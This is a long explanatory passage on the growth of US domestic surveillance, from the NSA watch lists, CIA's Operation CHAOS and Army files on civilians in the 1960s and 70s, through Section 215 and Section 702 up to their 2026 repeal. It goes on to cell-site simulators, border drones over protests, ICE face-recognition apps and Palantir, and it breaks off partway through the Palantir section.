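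On October 1, 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the watch lists were of questionable legality and that it should stop sending the results to the FBI and the Secret Service. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director since August, had already suspended distribution. He complied, but maintained that the agency had collected Americans' messages only as "an incidental and unintended act". That was defensible for the interception, since the NSA was already monitoring those links for foreign intelligence, except for the drug circuits. But the selection of messages was deliberate, because analysts were searching for particular Americans by name.

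The list produced about 2,000 reports. The committee dates them to both 1967–73 and 1969–73. The later start is more likely because the NSA had destroyed the earlier material. The NSA estimated that a tenth of the reports came from messages between two Americans. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control of the protest groups. Raymond Wannall, an FBI intelligence official, testified that there had been "very little in the way of good product". Allen said that the NSA's work had prevented a major terrorist act, but the lists held ten foreign names for every American one, so the American names may have played no part in preventing it.

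The watch lists became public at a hearing on October 29, 1975, two years after they ended. Church opens the published record, *Intelligence Activities* (1975), by remarking that most Americans had never heard of the NSA. No statute yet forbade the programme, and the committee warned that a president could restart it at any time.

The NSA also kept files on about 75,000 Americans, many of whom had only been mentioned in an intercepted message. It created the files for foreign intelligence, but its security office also used them to check job applicants. The agency had destroyed them by October 1974.

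### CHAOS: the CIA's search for foreign direction

The CIA was trying to answer much the same question as General Yarborough, whether foreigners were behind the unrest. President Johnson pressed its director, Richard Helms, to find out in the summer of 1967, and on August 15 the agency ordered that a special group be set up to investigate. The Rockefeller Commission's *Special Operations Group* describes what became Operation CHAOS.

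Within three months the group had produced a study, which Helms delivered to Johnson in November 1967. It reported little evidence of foreign involvement in the peace movement and none of significant foreign funding. A 1968 paper traced student radicalism to alienation at home. In June 1969 Tom Charles Huston, an aide to President Nixon, complained that the CIA's collection seemed inadequate and gave the agency ten days to explain what it was doing. The CIA replied that communist governments encouraged the protests through propaganda, but that it had seen very little evidence of funding or training and none of control. Its reports of June 1970 and January 1971 reached the same conclusion.

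The White House responded to these findings by demanding more collection, and the CIA added staff and agents, partly to prove its conclusion right. Such a search has no obvious stopping point, because a worried president can always suppose that investigators who find no hidden foreign direction have not looked hard enough. The CIA also could not look for foreign contacts without knowing who the Americans were. The commission accepted this and thought the declared mission proper, but judged that the agency had accumulated far more domestic information than the task required.

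Much of the excess came from indexing. Staff entered every name mentioned in the reports they received into a computer, whether or not the person was a suspect. The index grew to more than 300,000 people and organisations, nearly all of them American and with no apparent connection to espionage. The group kept about 13,000 files, including some 7,200 on individual citizens. A Church Committee passage reproduced by Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, puts the number of files on citizens at about 7,500. The files the commission sampled consisted largely of unprocessed FBI reports and press clippings. One file covered Grove Press, apparently because it had published a book by Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. CHAOS analysts also filed reviews of the sexually explicit film *I Am Curious (Yellow)* because Grove had produced it.

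CHAOS also used fewer than 30 agents of its own. Most worked abroad, but an agent posing as a radical in Paris or Algiers first needed a credible record as one in the United States. The CIA had them join American groups or chose people who already belonged to them, and it kept what they happened to report. Under a related CIA project, whose case officers shared their reports with CHAOS, one trainee became an officer of a dissident group, and another advised a congressional campaign and reported on its behind-the-scenes activity. The CIA eventually used three CHAOS agents for plainly domestic work, sending one to Washington in 1971 to get close to the organisers of the May Day antiwar demonstrations.

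The CIA's leaders knew that they were near the limits of the agency's charter. When Helms sent the 1968 paper to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, he noted that its section on American students was "not within the charter of this Agency". CHAOS worked from a vaulted basement, and staff justified its secrecy partly as protecting the privacy of the people in the files. The secrecy also kept out anyone who might have objected. The CIA's own inspectors could not see the project's files during a review in 1972, and the commission found no sign that anyone had consulted the general counsel. Even so, a group of fourteen middle managers questioned the project in memoranda in 1971, and one division wanted nothing to do with it.

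At its height the operation had a staff of 52, and it sent more than 3,000 memoranda to the FBI. Its work declined as the war wound down, and the agency closed it on March 15, 1974. The public learned of it only that December, when Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* on the CIA's domestic spying. His story prompted the inquiries of 1975.

### The Army's files on civilians

The Army's surveillance had a military purpose rather than a foreign one. Presidents and governors could call on soldiers to stop riots, and the Army argued in a May 1968 plan that troops could restore order and leave quickly only if commanders knew the causes of the violence beforehand. Commanders do need maps, police contacts and some warning, but they have less need for the names of people who attend meetings.

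The Army called the programme CONUS Intelligence, after its abbreviation for the continental United States. It began after the riots of 1965, when agents who ran security checks started to note political activity as a sideline, according to Bluhm's *Army Agency Had 18,000 Names on File*, a 1971 summary of a *New York Times* report. By 1969 the agents were filing 1,200 incident reports a month. They had information on about 18,000 civilians from that operation alone. The Church Committee later estimated that Army intelligence files of all kinds had covered about 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971.

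A staff report for the Senate Judiciary Committee lists separate computer files for incidents and biographical data, and further collections at regional commands. In a passage of its official history quoted by Free Government Information, the Army concedes that it built a system for monitoring "virtually all political protest in the United States".

Agents also worked undercover. The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* describes O'Brien, an agent in the Army's 113th intelligence group who went to rallies and meetings every week, often posing as a reporter. O'Brien told a Senate subcommittee that his superiors could not tell the Weathermen, a violent offshoot of the student movement, from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker charity.

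Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the programme in a magazine article in January 1970, and several members of Congress wrote to the Army asking for an explanation. Ervin held hearings a year later. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Surveillance of civilians*, at least four Army agents were due to testify about what they had done. Bluhm's summary dates the end of the operation to 1969, but the 1971 hearings and a Defense Department directive of the same year suggest that the Army's interest in civilians continued after that.

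The courts did little to help the people in the files. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Westmoreland* (1971), a federal judge in Illinois compared the Army's agents to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent films, and suggested that they mostly clipped newspapers. He had a point about the clippings, as the CHAOS files also show, but O'Brien's weekly missions went beyond clipping newspapers.

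In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued that the Army's surveillance discouraged people from speaking freely. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they could not sue over this deterrent effect without showing some specific harm, present or threatened. The ruling, which came a week after *Keith*, makes this kind of surveillance hard to challenge, because people can't sue over an Army file they don't know about, and those who find out may be unable to show any harm beyond their own unease.

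### COINTELPRO and the reforms

The FBI's COINTELPRO, which ran from 1956 to 1971, was domestic from the start, so it was not mission creep in the sense used here. The Church Committee called its full name, "counterintelligence program", a misnomer in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*. The Bureau tried to stop Americans from speaking, teaching and meeting, contacted their employers, and encouraged violence between the Black Panther Party and its rivals. COINTELPRO also made the other programmes more dangerous, because the FBI was using the NSA's watch-list reports to find leads on activists while running it.

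Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and in the House in 1977. President Ford issued an executive order in February 1976 that restricted the agencies' activities at home, and President Carter replaced it with a stricter one in January 1978. That October Carter signed FISA, which created the special surveillance court.

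## Phone records and Section 702: foreign-intelligence databases searched for Americans, 2001 to 2026

Congress wrote FISA for surveillance of one target at a time. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA bypass the court FISA had created. In a secret programme called Stellarwind, the agency collected the content of some international calls and emails. It also collected records of who had contacted whom, including for calls within the United States. Newspapers revealed part of the programme in December 2005, and the government then looked for statutes that could support it. In 2006 it moved the phone-records collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Section 702, passed in 2008, codified other parts of Stellarwind, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

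### Section 215 and the phone records

Section 215 allowed the FBI to ask the surveillance court for "any tangible things" relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation, such as a car-hire firm's records on a suspect. In May 2006 the court accepted a much broader reading. The government argued that every call record was relevant because analysts could find terrorists' unknown associates only by searching all of them. On that basis, several large phone companies sent the NSA daily records of their customers' calls. The records listed the two numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not names or content, and the NSA kept them for five years.

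The court allowed the collection but restricted the searches. An analyst had to start from a "seed" number that the NSA reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group. The analyst could then look at three rings of numbers: the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The NSA approved fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, calculated that if every number had 75 contacts, a single search would reach 5,625 numbers in the second ring and more than 420,000 in the third. President Obama removed the third ring in January 2014.

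By then the NSA had already broken the rule about seeds on a large scale. In January 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. NSA lawyers had taken the rule to cover only records already in the archive. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this central safeguard, on which the court had relied in approving the programme for nearly three years, had "never functioned effectively".

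The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders. In January 2014 PCLOB concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise it. The board reasoned that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them. It also found that the statute gave records to the FBI, not the NSA, and did not cover a daily supply of records that did not yet exist when the court signed the order. The board saw no sign of bad faith by officials, and it found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab and was not planning an attack.

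In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that the statute had never authorised the collection. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a few weeks later, and the bulk programme ended that November. Under the replacement, phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those within two steps of an approved number. This narrower programme still brought in 534 million records in 2017, from orders that covered 40 targets. In 2018 the NSA began deleting everything it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some records it had no right to hold. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The NSA had stopped using it by then, and its legal basis expired in March 2020.

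That September the appeals court in California held that the bulk collection had broken FISA and might well have been unconstitutional, although it upheld Moalin's conviction. It also found that officials' public claims about how important the phone records were to his case did not match the classified evidence.

The phone records programme kept its counter-terrorism purpose throughout, unlike the watch lists of the 1960s, which drifted from foreign influence to civil disturbances. But officials and judges secretly reinterpreted a power to obtain particular records so that it covered everyone's, and outsiders had no chance to object for seven years.

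### How Section 702 works

Section 702 covers the content of communications, and its stated targets are all foreign. ODNI describes the procedure in detail, and an American's messages can enter it at the fourth step:

1. **Certification.** Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court the categories of foreign intelligence they want, with rules for choosing targets, minimization and searching. The categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs. The court reviews the rules and the agencies' past breaches of them. It can refuse, and in February 2025 it turned down the first version of the drug certification because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter test for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.
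2. **Choice of targets.** The NSA or the FBI picks a foreigner abroad and records why it expects to obtain foreign intelligence. It then lists the email addresses or phone numbers the person uses. No judge approves the individual choice, though the Justice Department reviews the NSA's choices afterwards. ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. The number of people may be lower, because ODNI counts each address separately until it knows that one person uses several.
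3. **Collection.** The government directs American communications companies to hand over the messages.
4. **Incidental collection.** The messages include whatever Americans wrote to the target, like those of the accountant in Ohio who wrote to the broker in Dubai.
5. **Storage.** The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) can each hold unedited messages, usually for up to five years. The FBI receives only those of targets relevant to its own full national security investigations, about 3% of the total in 2025.
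6. **Queries.** Staff search their own agency's holdings. A search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, whether the search term belongs to an American or a foreigner.

The FBI's 3% is still more than 10,000 targets. These targets all relate to FBI investigations, so they are probably more likely than the average target to be in touch with people in the United States. The FBI can also make arrests, and until 2024 its rules let it search the data purely for evidence of ordinary crime.

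### Searches for protesters and donors

In an April 2022 opinion, released a year later, the surveillance court described searches that had little to do with foreign intelligence. According to PBS, FBI officials in June 2020 ran searches on more than 100 people arrested in connection with unrest and racial justice protests. The FBI said these searches were likely to return foreign intelligence, but most of the FBI's reasons are redacted in the published opinion. An analyst also ran 13 searches on people suspected of taking part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, to see whether they had foreign ties. The Justice Department later decided that those searches were unlikely to find either foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

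An analyst also ran one batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the ground that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard. Press accounts of the opinion put the total number of improper searches at more than 278,000. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that the FBI also wrongly searched for the communications of members of Congress, a congressional chief of staff, political commentators and journalists.

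The reasoning resembles that of General Yarborough, who asked the NSA in 1967 whether foreigners were behind the protest movement. In both cases, officials used suspected foreign influence on a movement as a reason to look up its members by name. But the NSA kept its watch-list reports out of its ordinary files, whereas the FBI's systems logged these searches, so Justice Department lawyers could find them and report them to a court.

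### What the query counts measure

The official counts have fallen far more than any change in counting method can explain. ODNI's figures for the FBI run from December to November because the surveillance court ordered quarterly reporting on that cycle.

| Year to November | FBI U.S.-person queries | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million; about 2.96 million without duplicates | Includes about 1.9 million terms from searches for possible victims of foreign hacking |
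| 2022 | 204,090; 119,383 without duplicates | First year for which ODNI removed duplicates |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Before the reform law |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Reform law in force from April; searches with a filter tool missing |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Searches with a similar tool reportedly missing |

Until the report on 2022, the FBI counted a search each time someone ran it. It now counts each search term once, however many employees use it and however often. The drop from 2021 to 2022 is very large by either method. In *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the government compares the 2025 figure with that of 2022, a drop of 94%. The drop from 2023 to 2025 is 87%.

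The count of U.S.-person queries can overstate the number of Americans involved. One person may have ten search terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The FBI also has a tool that runs many searches together, and if one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI's systems record all 50 as U.S.-person queries.

The FBI's queries about Americans rose 34% in 2025, to 7,413, from a low base. ODNI says the number "increased slightly". Of these queries, 3,934 concerned people under investigation and 786 were meant mainly to protect the person searched for, such as the victim of a hack. About 2,700 fall in neither group, partly because the FBI began recording these purposes only in January 2025 and its counts for both groups exclude test searches and cases where the user was unsure.

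By this measure, the FBI is also no longer the main user of such searches. The NSA, the CIA and the NCTC together reported 7,724 American search terms for content in 2025, up from 3,755 in 2023. The totals are not quite comparable, since the NSA counts terms its lawyers approve, including some it never uses.

### The 2024 reforms and the searches nobody counted

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024. An FBI employee must now choose to include Section 702 data in a search, write down a reason for searching for an American, and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans searches made only for evidence of a crime, except to save lives or to meet the government's duties to disclose evidence in litigation. Searches under the disclosure exception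 rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, which ODNI attributes to variation in the number and type of court cases.

CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters credit the law with 56 changes. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, calls them the most significant reforms since 2008. But many of the changes wrote into law rules the FBI had already adopted, and more than half of the fall in searches for Americans between 2022 and 2025 came before the law passed. Putting the rules in a statute still has some value, because a later FBI director cannot drop them without Congress.

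The government reports that it reviews all of the FBI's searches for Americans and that 98.9% comply with the rules. If so, the FBI broke the rules about 80 times in 2025. But reviewers can check only searches that the system records. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in an FBI system that let a user select a foreign target's phone number or email address, see a list of the people who had been in touch with it, and pick one of them to read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated this as a search, so it had recorded no reason, sought no approval and left these searches out of the statistics. The Justice Department told the court that it had switched the filter off in early 2025.

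In a March 2026 opinion, the surveillance court reportedly found that the FBI was using another tool of the same kind and that the NSA and CIA were using similar ones. The court required the agencies to re-engineer the tools to follow the rules on searches for Americans, according to talking points described by The American Prospect (2026). The administration planned to appeal.

Gerstell argues that most searches with the first filter would probably have complied anyway, since users were looking within material they could already read, but he concedes that the data to confirm this is missing. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center responds that the searches plainly met the legal definition of a query. On the evidence so far, the published totals for 2024 and 2025 are minimums. The large fall since 2021 is probably real, because the new approval steps discourage casual searching, but nobody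 knows how much of it came from people moving to a tool that didn't count searches.

The 2024 law also widened the range of companies that must help with collection. The government never formally named the businesses it had in mind, but CyberScoop reports that the target was data centres. The Biden administration promised to apply the new wording only to that kind of business. The Trump administration has made no such promise, according to Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology. Senator Mark Warner tried to narrow the wording, but his change never became law.

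### Value and the case for a warrant

The government's strongest evidence concerns Section 702 as a whole. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief contained information from the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). The administration also credits Section 702 with stopping a planned attack on a Taylor Swift concert in 2024. Its record is much better than that of Section 215, in which PCLOB found little value when it examined particular cases.

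But critics who want a warrant generally do not object to watching foreigners. They want a judge to approve searches for Americans in what the agencies have already collected. The share of the president's brief that draws on Section 702 does not measure how useful those searches are, and the concert plot is of little help in judging them because the suspects were in Austria.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog whose post favoured renewal, reports that PCLOB's staff reviewed the programme before the 2026 deadline and learned of threats to life and infrastructure that searches for Americans had helped to stop. ODNI adds that a search can clear people, for example when an analyst finds that a traveller who seemed to be a terrorist only shares the terrorist's name.

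PCLOB's position has shifted with its membership. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended stricter limits, including court approval, because of the number of searches and breaches. The journalist Eric Tucker reported that two Republican members refused to sign and argued that the proposal would destroy a crucial part of the programme. President Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats in January 2025, and the board had one member when its staff found in a 2026 report that the 2024 reforms were working. That finding deserves some weight because the staff had access to classified material, but the board had no other member who could dissent.

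The argument over requiring a warrant is largely about timing. Officials say that searching the database for an American is often the first step in checking a tip, before anyone could show probable cause. Hacking victims are an even harder case, because there may never be probable cause against someone who has done nothing wrong. Supporters of a warrant rule reply that it can include exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent. An amendment with such exceptions failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

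The lower counts weaken both sides' arguments. A rule that required a warrant only before someone reads an American's messages would produce far fewer than 7,413 applications, because several search terms can belong to one person and many searches return nothing. It would also be far easier to run than it would have been in 2021. The full 7,413 applications would overwhelm the surveillance court, which issued 278 orders based on probable cause in 2025. Critics can no longer point to millions of recorded searches, but the filter tools support their view that the executive branch should not be the only one checking its own work.

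Courts disagree on whether searches for Americans need a warrant. The surveillance court held in 2024 that they do not. In February 2025, a New York court ruled that a warrant was needed in the terrorism case of Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident whom agents arrested in 2011 as he boarded a flight to Turkey. Agents had searched over many months, and the government could not explain how asking a judge would have hindered them. The court still allowed the evidence because the agents had followed the rules of the time, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hasbajrami's appeal was pending in March 2026.

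### Repeal in June 2026 and the fight over renewal

The 2024 law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it for ten days and then until June 12, but could not agree on a longer renewal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for the law collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead ODNI temporarily. Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12.

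Collection continued because the law let existing court orders run until they expired. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies must still comply and are legally protected when they do, according to the Congressional Research Service. After that date, the government would generally have to show a judge probable cause for each target.

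Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, were already looking for a way around the repeal. On June 6 they asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies identify other ways to collect the same information and, "if necessary", draft an executive order. Depending on its terms, such an order could put part of this surveillance back under the president's authority alone, as it was in 2001.

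Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, which gave supporters of renewing Section 702 a reason to hurry. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wants to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to renew the law before January, because afterwards "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director wrote to Congress in November that delay would put lives at risk. Himes is right that reform is likelier in the new Congress, which is also a good reason for opponents of renewal to wait.

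On November 12 a coalition of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The groups want a warrant rule and a ban on buying Americans' data from brokers. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought such changes for years, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

Members of Congress are debating the renewal without a public version of the court's latest ruling. Cotton and Warner asked in April for its release within 15 days. The 2024 law also gives the government 180 days to review significant rulings for publication, which for a ruling issued in March ended in September. The opinion was still secret, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4. Negotiators had not decided by November 18 whether to include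 Section 702 in the defence bill, and that paper mentions no later decision.

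## Equipment and software moved from war zones and borders to domestic policing

Section 702 data stays with a handful of agencies, and one court supervises how they search it. Equipment and software spread more easily. A manufacturer can sell the same device to the Army and then to a county sheriff, and one agency can lend its tools to another. The new user often works under different rules, and sometimes nobody enforces them.

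### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator is a radio that imitates a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it, which lets the operator identify and locate them. Second-generation networks do not require a mast to prove its identity, so a simulator on those networks can also intercept calls and texts (Mayer, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jonathan Mayer*). Newer networks do require proof, but an operator can often force a phone back onto the old standard. Models sold to police usually had a range of about a thousand feet.

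Harris Corporation trademarked the best-known cell-site simulator, the StingRay, in 2003. According to The Intercept, the military, intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement used it first. Federal agents had already used similar devices in the United States, and in 1995 the FBI used one to find the hacker Kevin Mitnick. Local police got the devices later, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says they did so through federal transfers and grants, including a programme that prepares cities for terrorism, and with money seized from suspects. In 2015 a Baltimore detective testified that the city's police had used their simulator about 4,300 times since 2007, mostly in ordinary criminal cases.

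Police should have sought warrants to use this equipment. Many state and local forces instead applied for "pen register" orders, which were designed for devices that record dialled numbers and required police to show only that the information was relevant to an investigation. The FBI also made police sign non-disclosure agreements about the equipment, so some judges did not know what they were approving. Cato describes a prosecution that collapsed because the government refused to tell the court about the device.

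The House Oversight Committee's *Bipartisan Committee Staff Report* (2016) counted 310 cell-site simulators at the Justice Department and 124 at DHS. The two departments had spent more than $95 million on the technology in five years. The committee's investigation led both to require a warrant. But Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023) reports that DHS's inspector general later found that the Secret Service and ICE's investigative branch did not always get the separate court order that the law requires on top of the warrant. The cases dated from 2020 and 2021, according to The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says*.

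Mayer argued that state and local police commit a federal crime whenever they operate a simulator, but knew of no case in which the Justice Department had prosecuted anyone for it. The department was unlikely to prosecute police forces that had bought their devices with federal grants.

### Border drones over protests

The Predator began as a military reconnaissance aircraft. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that guards the border, has flown an unarmed version since 2005 to detect illegal crossings, according to Jalopnik's *Predator Drones Are Being Flown Over Protesters In Los Angeles*. In 2011 CBP lent a Predator and its crew to a sheriff in North Dakota, helping him find armed members of a farming family after a dispute over six stray cows. It was one of the first known cases in which such a drone helped police arrest Americans at home.

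Lending has since become routine. According to 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*, flight logs obtained through a records request show that CBP flew drones for ICE and other agencies between March 2024 and March 2025.

According to DroneXL (2025), the government had long had a policy against flying drones like the Predator over demonstrations because the First Amendment protects speech and assembly. DHS nevertheless sent a Predator over Minneapolis in May 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. On a weekend in June 2025, CBP flew Predators over Los Angeles during protests against ICE raids. The aircraft flew without a callsign, which made them harder to identify. CBP acknowledged the flights only after hobbyists and reporters had identified the aircraft from flight data and radio traffic (404 Media, *CBP Confirms It Is Flying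 Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*). The flights continued for at least four more days.

According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, DHS said that the aircraft were supporting federal officers, including ICE's, and denied that it was "engaged in surveillance of First Amendment activities". The military news site SOFX reproduced a June 10 post in which the department shared what it called drone footage of "LA rioters" and told California's politicians to call off their "rioting mob". That use of the footage had nothing to do with protecting officers. Defenders of the flights, cited in palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance*, say that the aircraft give the authorities useful and detailed information. Some people in Los Angeles committed crimes that week, but a camera above a crowd also films the peaceful people in it. The policy against such flights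 failed because the department that wanted to fly could set it aside.

### Face recognition, from the airport to the street

Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan carried handheld scanners to check faces, irises and fingerprints against lists of suspected insurgents. At American airports, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares travellers' faces with the photographs on their travel documents. Mobile Fortify, the phone app that immigration officers now use, adapts the idea of the handheld scanner and connects to CBP's system.

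ICE needed to do little to adopt the app, which it began using on May 20, 2025. CBP owns and runs the matching software, which it gets from the Japanese company NEC, and the app "simply displays the results to ICE users", according to a copy of the department's AI inventory on DHS AI Explorer. ICE has no contract with NEC and did not test the models itself. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) found from federal records that the databases behind the app contain more than 1.2 billion face images, far more than the 200 million advocates had cited.

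Under DHS's privacy policy, an app that collects biometric data is supposed to go through a full privacy impact assessment, with public notice. The agencies instead relied on a much shorter screening form, completed in February 2025, in which they acknowledged that the app takes faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group EPIC (2025) points out that the form recorded that a full assessment was necessary, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE judged that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by Democratic staff of the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC), objects that the older documents cover the basic technology but not officers photographing people in the street. Both critics have an agenda, but anyone can check their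 point against the form.

On paper, the Trump administration's rules on government AI were stricter, requiring agencies to bring "high-impact" systems up to minimum standards by April 3, 2026, or stop using them. In January, officers were already using Mobile Fortify in the field, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment, according to FedScoop. DHS published a revised inventory months after the deadline with most of the missing safeguards filled in, but nobody outside the department knows what happened in between. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) also reports that DHS relabelled ICE's licence-plate reader, in use since September 2025, as a "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries. Pilot status can exempt a system from the standards.

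By then a similar app had reached local police. It launched in September 2025, four months after ICE got Mobile Fortify, according to the internal DHS document behind Cox's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026), though that story described the app as a plan. The app is for officers at the roughly 1,300 agencies that have agreed to make immigration arrests for ICE. When an officer scans a face, the app searches more than 250 million government records, then either tells the officer not to detain the person or gives a code to use when contacting ICE. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years. It concedes in the document that some may show U.S. citizens, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

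Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that the document does not make clear whether police need grounds for a stop before they scan someone. If they don't, officers could photograph passers-by at will. False matches would make this worse, and Mobile Fortify has already produced some, though it is unclear whether the local app uses the same technology.

### Protesters in the immigration agencies' records

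The best evidence that immigration officers have used these tools on protesters is what Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June 2026. He said the department had used face recognition on people outside Delaney Hall, a detention centre in Newark, and had found some who had also been at protests in Oregon. Police had arrested dozens of people at Delaney Hall, some accused of assaulting officers. Identifying an assailant from a photograph is normal police work, but attending two protests is not a crime. Mullin's reported remarks don't make clear whether the department scanned only suspects. He also promised to find and arrest even those who "verbally assault" officers, which does not suggest a high threshold for treating someone as a suspect.

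ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter of April 21, 2026 that ICE keeps no database of citizens who protest against it. He also wrote that ICE collects personal and biometric details at protests to protect officers and to identify people "reasonably believed to be involved in, or directly supporting" possible crimes. ICE keeps these details as an official record even if it does not arrest the person. Michigan Public's *ICE denies having a protester database* (2026) quotes both parts of the letter. They are compatible because Lyons denied only that DHS had a "separate, standalone database" of people it had not arrested, so their details may well be in systems it already had. According to HSGAC, the letter also allows ICE to share such records with other agencies and foreign partners that have a "need to know".

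The evidence for a deliberate programme to track protesters is weaker. CNN, citing internal correspondence, reported that a DHS official had told agents on temporary duty in Minneapolis in January to collect images, licence plates and identification from protesters. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, citing two unnamed senior officials, described secret watch lists with code names such as "Bluekey" and "Slipstream". NPR could not confirm either report. Lyons was asked about all of DHS but answered only for ICE, saying it does not use the named lists. ICE had still not handed over the January memo when Senator Markey and Representative Frost, both Democrats, asked for it again on July 1 (Markey and Frost, 2026).

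Some people who watched agents at work say the agents recorded them. In Portland, Maine, Colleen Fagan was filming an operation when agents appeared to photograph her face and licence plate. In her video, described by WYSU (2026), a masked agent tells her that "we have a nice little database" and that she is now considered a domestic terrorist. The agent may have been bluffing to scare her off. Xenia Pantos, who had also stopped to watch agents in Portland, was driving a car belonging to their spouse, Carly Williams. Williams says someone from DHS called hours later and warned that people who did this were going onto a terrorist watch list. When the couple drove back from Canada in March in a different car, a border officer asked about the car Pantos had driven in January. That suggests the officer could see a record of the earlier incident, but the only evidence is the couple's own account,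 and they are suing the government. DHS declined to comment on their account.

In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, the advocates Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) call Mobile Fortify integral to the operation in Minnesota, where the city of Minneapolis estimates that agents made 4,000 arrests. Bloomberg's records lend this claim some support, since they show agents pulling images when they detained protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

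DHS says it has no database of "domestic terrorists". It says it monitors threats, assaults and obstruction and refers them to the appropriate police, using methods that are constitutional and respect privacy. It will not reveal those methods, so outsiders cannot check its account. Whether DHS has such a database makes no difference to someone an officer stops at the border if the same record is in an ordinary enforcement file.

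### Palantir's data-linking software

Palantir's software links records that its customers already hold or buy, so that an analyst can go from a name to a car, an address and the other people who have lived there. The CIA's investment fund, In-Q-Tel, was an early backer, and soldiers later used the software to trace networks of bomb-makers in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Palantir needed customers outside intelligence, and ICE became one. In 2014 ICE ordered a case-management system for its criminal investigators, who pursue smugglers and traffickers. Deportation officers belong to a separate branch, and for years Palantir cited that separation when critics objected to the contract. But documents that campaigners later obtained showed that agents had used the system in a 2017 operation against relatives who had come forward to take in migrant children.

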